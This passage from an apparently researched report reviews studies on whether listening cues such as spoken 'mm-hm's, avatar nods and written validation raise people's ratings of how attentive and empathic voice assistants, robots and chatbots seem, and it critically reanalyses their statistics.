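A master's thesis from San Francisco State University, *The impact of backchannels on the perception of listening competence*, used a design closer to ordinary ratings. It defined a competent listener as one who understands, pays attention and is friendly. The first experiment varied the number of backchannels in an audio clip heard by 70 people, and the second varied their placement in a clip heard by 30. Both were inconclusive, and both were small enough that they could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size. If each compared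 two equal groups, the first could reliably detect only a difference of at least about two thirds of a standard deviation, and the second only one of at least about a full standard deviation.

Recent avatar studies have mixed results on whether listening cues affect ratings. In *Real-time Generation of Various Types of Nodding for Avatar Attentive Listening System* (2025), 45 people watched videos of avatars and gave the highest scores to the version that predicted nods and spoken backchannels separately. Its advantage over a conventional version was especially large for attentiveness. But *TANDE* (2026) found no significant difference in young adults' ratings of rapport, empathy or engagement between verbal and nonverbal backchannels from an empathic avatar. The paper suggests that the quality of what the avatar says may matter more. This would fit the experiments with single tokens, where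 raters had little else to judge.

Nods may not need to suit the conversation. *Real-time Generation of Listener Nodding via Prediction of Kinematic Parameters* (2026) compared an avatar's nods when a model fitted their movement to the context and when their movement was partly random. Observers rated the two kinds about equally on every measure, although some of the partly random nods were large upward ones made when the speaker was clearly going to continue. The observers were watching recordings, and someone talking to the avatar might have found those nods odd.

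### When a cue is informative

None of this means that listening cues between people are worthless, since distracted listeners do behave differently on average, for instance by giving fewer signals of understanding, as Malisz, Włodarczak and colleagues (2012) note. How much a speaker can learn from a cue depends on how much more often attentive listeners produce it than inattentive ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

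odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (chance of the cue if attentive ÷ chance of the cue if inattentive)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker starts out 75 percent sure that her friend is listening, or odds of 3 to 1. If attentive listeners say "mm-hm" at 80 percent of suitable moments and inattentive ones at 60 percent, an "mm-hm" raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If 20 percent of attentive listeners gasp at the right point in the story and only 1 percent of inattentive ones do, a gasp raises the original 3 to 1 odds to 60 to 1, or 98 percent.

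A cue can seem attentive without being a sign of attention. Attentive listeners tend to speak more loudly, so it is reasonable for raters to favour a loud "mhm". But Oertel, Lopes and colleagues cite a study in which distracted listeners produced complex head gestures relatively more often than attentive ones, while raters in their own study preferred nods with more up-and-down movements. They caution that the two studies measured different things. If both results hold, though, raters who favour elaborate nods are rewarding a cue that is slightly more typical of distracted listeners.

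Collins (2024), in *From Conversation to Connection*, divides listening into attention, processing and expression. In people these stages are connected, because someone who reads adverts while listening to a story has less attention left for following it and reacting to it. People can still fake expression, however, and Collins pointed out in *When listening is spoken* (2022) that deception becomes possible as soon as listeners have to express their attention. She recommends adding paraphrases, callbacks to earlier remarks and follow-up questions, which someone who has missed the content can't easily produce.

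A developer can build a machine's expression without the other two stages. A program that says "mm-hm" at 80 percent of pauses is equally likely to say it whether or not the rest of the system has understood the sentence. A user who was 75 percent sure of being understood should therefore remain 75 percent sure after hearing it. If she interprets it as she would a friend's "mm-hm", she will end up too confident. The machine can also sound more attentive without making more effort or understanding more. In *On Data Driven Parametric Backchannel Synthesis for Expressing Attentiveness in Conversational Agents*, Oertel, Gustafson and Black made a synthetic "mhm" louder and longer in small steps, without changing the system's comprehension. After five steps, 81 percent of raters judged it the more attentive one.

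Across products, the cue could even go with worse understanding. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, someone who chose between Raon-SpeechChat and GPT-Realtime-2.1 by their "mm-hm"s would have chosen the model that understood less.

Listening cues may still reflect real attention in some AI systems. If the same model interprets the user's words and decides when and how to respond, a misunderstanding may show up in the response, as it does when a human listener says "how lovely" at the wrong moment. Even a plain "mm-hm" could be informative if the model didn't produce it when it couldn't interpret what the user said. To test this, a researcher would have to compare how often a given system produces "mm-hm" before correct answers and before incorrect ones.

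## Do listening cues raise ratings of a machine that has understood nothing?

People can find sense in replies that have nothing to do with what they said. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described an experiment in which ten students each explained a personal problem to a man they took for a trainee counsellor, then asked him at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. The man was an experimenter whose answers had been set in advance using a table of random numbers. The students mostly took his answers as advice. When one answer contradicted another, they looked for a reason, such as that he now knew more about them.

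ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, did a little more with its input. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and reworked part of it into a question or remark. When it found no keyword, it could reply with a written continuer such as "please go on". In *Alexa as an Active Listener*, Cho, Motalebi and colleagues (2022) quote Weizenbaum's warning about "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". They built a program that took in even less than ELIZA did.

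Garfinkel and Weizenbaum showed that people can feel understood by something that doesn't understand them, but they didn't show how much listening cues contribute to that feeling. Measuring this requires an experiment in which only some people get the cues. In the experiments so far, backchannels have sometimes made a machine seem a better listener. Participants in three of these experiments also rated empathy or emotional support, and backchannels alone didn't reliably raise those ratings in any of the three.

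### A smart speaker that processed no speech

Cho and colleagues wrote two programs for Amazon's Alexa smart speaker. Both asked the same four questions, on subjects such as time management and relationships, and left time for the user to answer. One was silent during the answers. The other said a quiet "hm", "yeah", "go on" or "I see" at preset intervals of 7 to 50 seconds, so it could interrupt the user mid-sentence. The researchers had first tried to make Alexa respond to what users said, for instance with "I am sorry to hear that" after bad news, but processing the speech took too long.

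Twenty people used each program and then rated Alexa as an active listener on a 10-point scale. The silent version averaged 2.56 and the version with backchannels 3.91 (p = .03, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 3 percent of the time if the cues had no effect). The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, but with only 40 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 points. Both averages are in the lower half of the scale, so the cues improved Alexa's rating without making it seem a good listener.

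Some of the rise may come from the questionnaire. One item asked whether Alexa "delivered a sense of agreement" when appropriate, and a silent speaker can hardly score well on that. Users may also wonder whether a silent device with no face is still on. Five people who used the silent version said in interviews that they missed having some sign that it was listening.

The cues also raised agreement with "The way Alexa talked to me irritated me" from 2.25 to 3.70 (p = .04), a slightly larger increase than in the listening score. One participant found an "okay" jarring because he thought he had triggered it. Another said that Alexa "responded to what I was saying", although it couldn't have, so he had supplied the connection himself, as Garfinkel's students did.

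Backchannels had no direct effect on perceived emotional support (p = .76), on how long people talked or on how their emotions changed during the session. According to the abstract, people who heard backchannels used more positive words, but the direct comparison showed no significant difference (p = .26). They did use more negative words, 0.70 percent of all words compared with 0.40, or about two extra words per conversation.

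The claims about positive words and emotional support rest on indirect effects. An indirect effect is an estimate of how much one thing influences another by way of a third, here how much backchannels raise emotional support by making Alexa seem a better listener. The researchers multiplied two numbers:

indirect effect = rise in perceived listening × extra support per point of perceived listening = 1.35 × 0.44 ≈ 0.60

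The first number comes from comparing the two groups. The second is only a correlation between two questionnaire scores that the same people gave in one sitting. Someone who likes Alexa, or who scores everything generously, will give high marks for both listening and support, which produces a positive correlation. Multiplying that correlation by the real rise in perceived listening then gives a positive "indirect effect", even if seeming to listen doesn't make people feel more supported.

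The rest of the calculation fits this suspicion. Cho and colleagues estimated the effect of backchannels by all other routes at −0.81, so the total effect was

0.60 − 0.81 = −0.21

which means that people who heard backchannels reported slightly less emotional support. If the cues had no effect on support at all, generous scoring would produce this same pattern, with a positive indirect effect and a negative remainder that roughly cancels it. Irritation could also account for the negative part, but the −0.81 was itself too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

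The indirect effects are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.03 to 1.46 for emotional support and from 0.007 to 0.85 for positive words. With a few different participants, either interval could have included zero. The researchers examined ten emotions but calculated an indirect effect only for enthusiasm, the only one significantly related to perceived listening. If all ten were unrelated to perceived listening and independent of one another, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would appear significantly related.

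### An avatar whose replies stayed the same

*TANDE* gave users much more to judge than four fixed questions, because its avatar held a conversation with them about a stressful event. The language model GPT-4o-mini generated the replies and also received an estimate of the user's emotion from a webcam. Each of 36 young adults talked to three versions of the avatar. The first looked at the user but otherwise stood still, the second nodded and gestured, and the third nodded, gestured and said "mhm". The same system produced the replies in all three.

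A timer triggered the nods and "mhm"s about eight times a minute, the average rate among young adults in a large collection of recorded conversations. The gaps varied randomly by up to 35 percent so that the avatar wouldn't seem mechanical. The timer ran only while the user was speaking or had just stopped, but what she said had no effect on it.

Ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement did not differ significantly between the versions of the avatar (p = .56, .49 and .26). Fourteen people preferred the nodding avatar, 12 the still one and 8 the one that also said "mhm", while two noticed no difference.

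A result like this can rule out large effects but not small ones. Each person rated all three versions, so the researchers could compare each person's scores across versions, a more sensitive test than comparing three separate groups. In a pilot with ten people, scores for different versions correlated at about .80. If that also held in the main study, 36 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions about 80 percent of the time. That is roughly a quarter of a point on the rapport scale, where pilot averages were around 3.5. If the correlation was only .50, the smallest difference detectable at that rate would be nearly half a standard deviation.

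*TANDE* would therefore very probably have detected an effect on empathy as large as the one Cho and colleagues found on perceived listening. But it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, which might still change how two closely matched products rank.

Opposite reactions to the "mhm" may also have cancelled out in the average rating. Thirteen people welcomed it as a sign of attention, while 15 disliked it or had mixed views. Some felt interrupted, and one said it sounded "more synthetic since I knew this wasn't honest feedback". This explanation works less well for nods, which 25 people described positively but which still did not raise the ratings. One of the 25 said that the avatar "nodded during key emotional moments", although a timer triggered the nods regardless of what was being said.

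The rater's gender affected empathy ratings more than the avatar's behavior did. Women rated the avatar's empathy higher than men did (p = .007), and this gap did not differ significantly between versions of the avatar. Two identical products could therefore receive different empathy scores if one had a higher proportion of women among its raters.

The two experiments can be reconciled if people recognise a backchannel as a sign of listening without concluding that the machine cares about them. Cho and colleagues found an effect on perceived listening but none on emotional support. *TANDE* found no effect on empathy but had no separate scale for listening.

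### Does the timing matter?

Badly timed cues could explain why the effects were so weak. *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) compared well-timed and badly timed nods by the Rapport Agent, an animated character that nods and shifts its posture in response to the speaker's voice and head movements. The agent detects features such as pitch and loudness but does not process the meaning of the words.

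Participants watched a training video about sexual harassment and then retold the story. In one group, the character responded to the speaker. In another, it replayed its movements for the previous speaker, so it nodded as often but at arbitrary moments. A third group saw a character that copied the head and body movements of a real listener, and a fourth spoke to a listener face to face. Everyone who spoke to a character believed it showed a real listener's movements.

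| Average rating by speakers (0 to 8) | Timed by program | Replayed | Copied from real listener | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport | 5.04 | 4.79 | 4.46 | 5.53 |
| "The listener and I understood each other" | 5.35 | 4.88 | 4.80 | 5.55 |
| Feedback was helpful | 5.73 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.85 |
| Feedback was distracting | 2.62 | 3.64 | 4.15 | 2.45 |

Well-timed nods scored slightly better than replayed ones on all four measures, but none of the differences was significant. With 24 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Engwall, Cumbal and Majlesi (2023), in *Socio-cultural perception of robot backchannels*, summarise the experiment as showing stronger rapport with the responsive character than with the mismatched one, but the original rapport ratings do not support this.

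The copied movements are more informative about what the ratings measure. They came from people who were really listening, yet speakers found this feedback significantly less helpful and more distracting than feedback from a program that did not understand the story. Gratch and colleagues suggest that the real listeners reacted mostly with facial expressions, which the equipment did not transmit, whereas the program always nodded or moved. Tracking errors may also have contributed. In either case, speakers could judge the listening only by the movements they saw.

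Speakers also rated mutual understanding with the responsive program almost as highly as with a person in the room. They believed a human was behind the character, which probably raised their ratings, so the same nods might raise ratings less among people who know they are talking to software.

Gratch and colleagues based their conclusion that timing matters on how people spoke, not on how they rated the character. They compared 12 pairs of speakers. Both speakers in a pair saw the same sequence of movements, one live and the other as a replay. Those who saw the replay used more fillers such as "um", averaging 15.75 compared with 8.00 for those who saw the movements live. But in the full groups of 24, the averages were 14.00 and 13.08. The result is suggestive at best, because the researchers drew the 12 pairs partly at random, as some recordings had played to several people, and a different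 draw might have shown a much smaller gap.

People who watch an artificial listener seem to notice timing more readily. In *Backchannels* (2011), Poppe and colleagues showed raters a video of a real speaker next to an animated listener. Raters found the listener more human-like when its backchannels matched the original human ones in timing and type than when the researchers randomized the timing or swapped nods and vocal sounds. Engwall and colleagues add that both too many and too few backchannels hurt the impression. *Perceptual evaluation of backchannel strategies for artificial listeners* used the same kind of side-by-side video to compare six rules for timing backchannels based on features such as the speaker's voice and gaze.

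Raters in these studies could concentrate on the listener because they weren't telling a story themselves. They also judged whether the behaviour looked human, not whether the listener seemed attentive or empathic. However, *Backchannel Behavior Influences the Perceived Personality of Human and Artificial Communication Partners* found that the style of feedback changed the personality observers saw in both people and a virtual robot. It had students rate people in eight-second clips for traits such as friendliness and dominance, then repeated the test with the robot re-enacting the people's behaviour. If an avatar's nods make it look friendlier, a third-party rater may also judge it more empathic.

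Studies with physical robots suggest that responsive timing raises ratings. *Embodied Active Listening* (2026) had 20 people interact with Miro, an animal-like robot that stayed still, gave responsive signals or gave random ones. Responsive signals increased perceived trust, although participants sometimes misinterpreted them. Trust could have risen because the robot seemed to listen or because it behaved more predictably, and 20 people is too few to tell which.

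In a 2017 study by Park and colleagues, children aged four to six also preferred telling stories to a robot that responded at suitable moments. Later papers differ on what the other robot did. According to *A Robot That Listens*, it gave backchannels at unsuitable moments, but Engwall and colleagues write that it gave none. The study is evidence about timing only if the first description is correct.

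### People may talk more without rating the machine higher

Backchannels can affect what users do even when questionnaires show no effect. In *Minimal Yet Big Impact*, Jang, Shin and Gweon (2024) tested Todak, a Korean voice agent that responded to users' speech with brief sounds and moving graphics. Its software predicted from the transcript whether to encourage the user, show understanding or express a matching emotion, so unlike the Alexa program, it processed some of what users said.

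Users of the version with backchannels talked for 499 seconds on average, compared with 370 seconds for users of the version without them. The users with backchannels also disclosed more about themselves, scoring 54.1 on a scale from 27 to 81, compared with 48.3 for the other group. The difference in talking time was largest when Todak asked about a current worry. The average answer to that question lasted 79 seconds with backchannels and 40 seconds without them.

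These averages cover only 55 of the 64 people recruited, because not everyone agreed to let the researchers collect their conversation logs. Each group started with 32 people, and the group with backchannels lost two while the other lost seven. If those seven withheld their logs because they had said something private, their group would look more reserved than it was. Jang and colleagues also reported no ratings of Todak, so their results cannot show whether the people who talked more found it more empathic.

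Cho and colleagues found no increase in talking time when backchannels came at fixed intervals. Users may talk more because of the backchannels' content, but the two studies also differed in language, questions and equipment. In Engwall and colleagues' own experiment, a robot led two people through a word game and gave more backchannels to the quieter one. This substantially narrowed the gap in their speaking time, which shows that the distribution of backchannels can matter as well as their content.

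In *A Robot That Listens*, a robot asked people personal questions, and software scored how expressive their faces were as they answered. When the robot used backchannels such as "uh-huh", the typical score rose from 17 to 44 out of 100, but people's ratings of its listening and empathy hardly changed. People may respond to these cues out of habit and still decide afterwards that the robot wasn't listening.

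A longer answer also gives a machine more information. If backchannels lead the woman with the late project to mention that her manager has already promised the client a date, an assistant that understands speech can give her better advice. The backchannels might then raise her rating indirectly, by helping the assistant understand her better. This could not happen with a program such as Cho and colleagues', which ignored the answers.

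### Do cues count most when users have little else to judge by?

*TANDE* suggests that its avatar's replies were good enough to make the nods and "mhm"s unimportant. In the Alexa study, the backchannels may have mattered because people heard only four fixed questions and had little else to judge. If this is right, backchannels should raise ratings most for machines that otherwise show few signs of understanding.

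*A Robot That Listens* offers a partial test. In one group, the robot asked nine fixed questions, starting with lighter ones such as "Would you like to be famous?", and gave no other response. In a second group, it added backchannels, timed by the pauses and pitch of the user's speech. A language model chose between responses like "oh wow!", "uh-huh" and "oh no..." according to whether the user's words were positive, neutral or negative. A third group heard these backchannels and a short reply that reflected the user's answer back.

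In the first two groups, average listening scores on a 4-point scale were 2.45 without backchannels and 2.60 with them, which was not a significant difference. Backchannels should have made a clear difference there, because users had little else to judge. Adding reflective replies raised the score to 3.40. The typical empathy score was 45.6 with neither, 45.8 with backchannels and 52.8 with both, but none of these differences was significant.

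With 20 people per group, the experiment cannot rule out a benefit from backchannels as large as the one in the Alexa study. It also had no group that heard reflective replies without backchannels, so it can't show whether backchannels matter less when the replies are good. The reflective replies had a larger effect on perceived listening, but they had to fit what the user had said, so that effect could come from the cue, the understanding behind it, or both.

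*TalkTive* (Ding, Kang and colleagues, 2022) tested backchannels where the machine's other contributions were even more limited. The program gave recorded instructions for a cognitive screening test to 36 older adults in Hong Kong. Twelve heard no backchannels, twelve heard sounds such as "hmm", and twelve heard these sounds plus encouragements such as "keep going". The program timed the backchannels from acoustic features and pauses, without recognising participants' words. A trained assessor judged about 89 percent of them appropriate.

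Participants then rated "She understood what I said" on a 7-point scale. The median was 6 without backchannels and 5 in the other groups. For "She listened attentively", the medians were 6.5 without backchannels, 5.5 with "hmm" and 7 with both "hmm" and encouragements. None of these differences was significant, but with 12 people per group, the study could detect only very large ones. Four of the 12 people who heard only "hmm" said they hadn't noticed any responses, including one who had received 31.

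Even without backchannels, people tended to agree that "she" had understood them, although the program gave its next instruction regardless of their answer. This is a reason for caution about any rating of understanding, because it shows that a system can get credit for understanding it doesn't have without using listening cues. The recorded human voice and the orderly sequence of tasks may have been enough. Much as in Garfinkel's experiment, the next turn always seemed to follow from the last.

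The table compares the studies that switched generic or emotional backchannels on and off and asked users for ratings. For *TalkTive*, it uses the group that heard only sounds such as "hmm".

| Study | What else users could judge | Change in listening rating | Change in empathy or support rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Four fixed questions from a speaker | Up 1.35 points out of 10 | Down about 0.2 points out of 10, not significant |
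| *A Robot That Listens* | Nine fixed questions from a robot with a face | Up 0.15 points out of 4, not significant | Up 0.2 points out of 100, not significant |
| Ding and colleagues | Recorded test instructions | Down 1 point out of 7, not significant | Not measured |
| *TANDE* | Tailored replies from an avatar | Not measured separately | No significant difference |

If cues mattered most when users had little else to judge by, the first three studies should show clear effects and *TANDE* should not. Only the Alexa study shows one. The robot's face and the screening program's human voice may have given users more to judge by than the fixed scripts suggest. But if the explanation is adjusted to allow for this, these studies can no longer contradict it.

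However, Cho and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cohn and colleagues in which users rated an Alexa chatbot higher overall when it added fillers like "um" and "mhmm" and interjections such as "Awesome". The chatbot also answered its users, so they weren't rating the cues alone. In addition, "Awesome" expresses enthusiasm and sometimes agreement, either of which could have raised the ratings without making the chatbot seem to listen.

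The explanation remains untested. *TANDE* leaves to future work whether backchannels matter more when the replies are poor. Testing this would require varying backchannels and reply quality separately.

This question matters for the voice models of 2026, which give users much besides backchannels to judge. Evaluations of these models have so far measured other things. Dong and colleagues scored timing and the answers that followed, and Züfle and colleagues asked how appropriate the backchannels sounded, but neither compared users' empathy ratings of the same model with backchannels on and off. Spoken backchannels probably did little to inflate ratings of the four commercial systems that Dong and colleagues tested, because those systems rarely produced them. That could change quickly as developers train models to acknowledge users more often.

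## How much of chatbots' high empathy scores comes from written listening cues?

Chatbots owe most of their reputation for empathy to written replies, which have no spoken listening cues such as "mm-hm". Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) started the discussion with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with an answer from a verified physician, and put the same questions to ChatGPT within a month of its release. Health professionals who were co-authors of the paper rated both answers without knowing who had written them. On a 5-point empathy scale, ChatGPT averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15.

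In one exchange, a person had splashed bleach into an eye and feared going blind. The physician replied in about 30 words, beginning "Sounds like you will be fine", then advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT began "I'm sorry to hear that", explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that would need a doctor, and ended by reassuring the person that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave the physician 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT 4.67. But ChatGPT's answer had more sympathy, more instructions and several times as many words, and any of these could explain its higher score.

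Many researchers have since repeated the comparison. Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, and found that chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on empathy than health professionals. With that difference, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73 percent of the time.

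Results varied widely around the average. Chatbots led by 2.08 standard deviations in a study of replies to patient complaints and by 1.91 in the study by Ayers and colleagues, but dermatologists led by 0.99 in another. Chance accounts for very little of the variation. In the review's one study with a validated scale, the chatbot led by only 0.15. That study covered just four patient emails, however, so the scale may not be the reason for the smaller lead.

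Outside medicine, chatbots also score higher than people on empathy. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed comparisons of empathic messages from AI and from people. According to Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, the review found a pooled AI advantage of 0.54 standard deviations, and all 19 of the pooled estimates favoured AI.

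When raters don't know who wrote a reply, they can judge only its text, so chatbots' lead in empathy scores must come from something in the text. It could come from the listening cues, the understanding and advice in the reply, or its length.

### What replaces "mm-hm" in a written reply

A user finishes typing a message before the chatbot responds, so a continuer such as "mm-hm" serves no purpose. The chatbot can show signs of listening only in the reply itself.

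Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the contents of such replies into ten empathic tactics, or identifiable moves in the writing. They drew up a first list from research on empathy and social support, and three people refined it while annotating replies phrase by phrase. The table illustrates each tactic with an invented reply to the woman with the late project. The last column is only a rough guide to how much of the message a writer has to take in to use each tactic, because the researchers did not classify tactics that way.

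| Tactic | Invented example | What the writer must take in |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | "I'm so sorry to hear that" | That the news is bad |
| Validation (V) | "It's completely understandable" | Almost nothing |
| Empowerment (E) | "You've got this" | Almost nothing |
| Paraphrasing (P) | "You're dreading telling your manager about the deadline" | What happened and how she feels |
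| Reappraisal (R) | "One late project won't decide your career" | What the problem is |
| Advice (A) | "Tell him today and bring a new date" | What the problem is |
| Information (I) | "Managers usually prefer an early warning" | What the problem is |
| Self-disclosure | "I missed a deadline last year too" | What the problem is |
| Assistance | "I'm here if you want to talk" | Almost nothing |
| Questioning | "How has he reacted to delays before?" | Who is involved and what she fears |

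Validation and emotional expression are the closest written equivalents of generic responses, since "I'm so sorry to hear that" fits almost any bad news. A paraphrase is specific because its content has to come from the message. The two kinds often appear in the same sentence. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed right now", the first three words are validation and the description of the feeling is paraphrasing under the annotation rules.

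A paraphrase is therefore partly evidence of understanding, but it can be weak. ELIZA produced something similar by rearranging the user's words. The annotators also tagged paraphrases whether or not they were correct, and the category includes guesses such as "You must be terrified".

In the first of two studies, GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in every reply, so the presence of a paraphrase, like an "mm-hm" at every pause, was no evidence that the model had understood the message. To judge that, a reader has to check whether the paraphrase is accurate. The raters saw the original post and could have checked, but nobody recorded whether they did.

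### A template for empathic replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 of the replies, and three language models wrote 303. The researchers coded each reply as a string of letters, with one letter for each tactic, and counted consecutive repeats of a tactic as one.

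To find patterns in these strings they used regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Square brackets mean "any of these letters" and a plus sign means "one or more times". So [PV]+ matches any unbroken run of paraphrasing and validation, such as V, PV or PVPV, and stops at the first other letter. A question mark makes an item optional. The shortest version of their template describes how a reply begins:

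X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

The reply may open with an emotional expression. It then paraphrases and validates in any order, may add another emotional expression or some encouragement, and moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. The researchers give the example of GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone who flew into rages over a game.

| Opening of the reply | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
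| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | Emotional expression | X? |
| Names the person's rage and frustration | Paraphrasing | [PV]+ |
| "It's understandable to" | Validation | [PV]+ |
| Restates that the person cares about the game | Paraphrasing | [PV]+ |
| "but it's concerning that" | Emotional expression | [XE]? |
| Restates that the rages have led to self-harm | Paraphrasing | [AIP]+ |

The same opening, with new paraphrases, would suit the woman with the late project: "I'm really sorry to hear that your project is late. It's understandable to dread telling your manager, but it's concerning that you've lost sleep over it."

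The rest of the reply is mostly six numbered suggestions. Longer versions of the template cover this part by alternating advice or information with more encouragement, and the longest version matches about 81 percent of the reply.

The next table shows how often replies matched the template. A reply that ended early still counted as matching the full template if a shorter version of the template covered all of it.

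| Writer | Opening matches | Full template matches | Part of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **101 posts** | | | |
| People with psychology degrees | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| **1,000 other posts** | | | |
| Top-voted Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
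| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

The researchers built the template from the smaller set of replies, so the larger set is the fairer test. A Claude model annotated the larger set and was only moderately accurate, particularly on validation and emotional expression, but the gap between people and models is far too large for annotation errors to explain. The high rate among the psychology graduates may reflect their training, and the researchers could not rule out that a few of the graduates had used AI.

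Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that models have learned a well-liked template. Five hundred people rated the replies to the 101 posts without knowing who had written them, and gave the human replies an average of 3.71 out of 5 and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. This is evidence that people like the models' replies, but the researchers did not report whether replies that fit the template scored higher than replies that didn't, so the template may have little to do with the ratings.

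Reddit users don't require the full template, since only 6 percent of the top-voted comments fit it. About two thirds of those comments included a personal experience, which the models never offered in the first study. However, votes aren't empathy ratings, and the commenters weren't competing with chatbots.

Simple counts of tactics don't explain the models' lead either. The psychology graduates paraphrased in 91 percent of their replies, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 100 percent. For that difference of 9 percentage points to explain the whole 0.47-point gap in ratings, paraphrasing would have to raise a reply's score by about 5 points, but the rating scale spans only 4.

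The total number of tactics doesn't explain the higher ratings either. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 used 10.5 and 10.9 tactics per reply, fewer than the 12.2 in human replies, but were still rated higher. Their replies were shorter relative to the number of tactics, with about 7 per 100 words compared with 5 in human replies. The density, order and wording of the tactics could still explain the ratings, as could the quality of what the replies said.

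Across the three models, only 1 to 11 percent of replies included a question, although a good follow-up question is one of the hardest signs of listening to fake. The format does little to encourage questions, because raters see a single reply and the person never answers.

### Do replies with more cues get higher ratings?

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) linked cues to ratings more directly. They reused 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions, with both answers to each. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer.

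In a 2 × 2 design, the researchers independently varied who had written each answer and who participants believed had written it. Participants gave higher ratings to answers they attributed to a physician, but answers the chatbot had written scored higher by a similar amount under either label.

The size of the chatbot's lead in empathy is uncertain. Chatbot answers averaged 3.25 overall and physicians' answers 2.60, a gap of 0.65 points. But chatbot answers averaged 3.30 under one label and 3.65 under the other, and an overall average can't be lower than both. The separate averages for each label give a gap of about 1 point. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the chatbot led by either calculation.

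Eleven students who didn't know chatbots were involved also scored the answers on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The table gives the main results. The effect size, d, is the average difference between the two answers to a question, divided by how much that difference varied from question to question. Values above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Feature | Chatbot | Physician | d |
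|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraged follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
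| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The chatbot's answers showed much more listening than the physicians' did, but they also differed in ways that have little to do with listening. The largest difference was that the physicians seemed hurried. The chatbot's answers also had clearly more structure and medical information. The "active listening" scores are impressions too, so a halo effect could have inflated them.

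Chatbots sometimes display fewer cues than people. One of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion instead of asking for ratings. Dermatologists used more in total than Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, although the model expressed compassion more often. Its developers had not instructed it to write empathically.

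Ruben and colleagues grouped features that tended to occur together to see which went with high empathy ratings. The four groups they found for the chatbot together explained 22 percent of the variation in its empathy ratings, while the three they found for the physicians explained 62 percent. A "relationship-oriented" group, which included validation, reassurance and active listening, predicted higher ratings for both. Seeming unhurried and collaborative also predicted higher ratings for the chatbot, as did clear structure with encouragement to follow up for the physicians.

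### Why 62 percent is not the cues' share of the gap

These percentages don't measure how much of the chatbot's lead comes from cues, because Ruben and colleagues analysed the chatbot's and the physicians' answers separately. The 62 percent concerns why some physicians' answers scored higher than other physicians' answers, and the 22 percent concerns differences among the chatbot's answers.

If every chatbot answer contained the same amount of validation, and this raised each answer's empathy score by one point, validation would explain none of the variation among chatbot answers but might explain their whole lead over physicians. Conversely, if chatbots and physicians used cues equally often, cues could explain most of the variation within both groups but none of the gap between them.

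The cues contribute b × (difference in cues) to the gap, as in the rating equation, but neither percentage gives b. For active listening, the chatbot exceeded the physicians by 0.85 units (2.41 − 1.56). If b were 0.2 rating points per unit, active listening would account for 0.17 points, or 26 percent of a 0.65-point gap in empathy ratings, while a b of 0.6 would raise that to 0.51 points, or 78 percent. Both values of b are invented, and both are compatible with the published 22 percent, because that figure also depends on how much the answers vary in other ways.

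Even the correct value of b from these data would only describe a correlation. Answers that show more active listening may also be longer or more accurate, and Ruben and colleagues didn't check accuracy. The groups of features also differed between the two kinds of writer, with seeming unhurried in the relationship-oriented group for physicians but not for the chatbot. With only about 65 answers of each kind, four unrelated predictors would explain around 6 percent of the variation by chance.

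If models follow a template, their answers may differ too little in their cues for the cues to explain much, so the lower figure for the chatbot doesn't mean that cues matter less when a chatbot uses them. This explanation fits the ratings of hurriedness, which varied half as much among chatbot answers as among physicians' answers, but not the ratings of validation, which varied more among the chatbot's answers.

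### Does a longer reply seem more empathic?

Length is easier to study because words can be counted. A long reply has room for more cues and more advice, and Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that readers may also take length as a sign of effort or concern. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. The researchers acknowledged that raters could have mistaken length for empathy.

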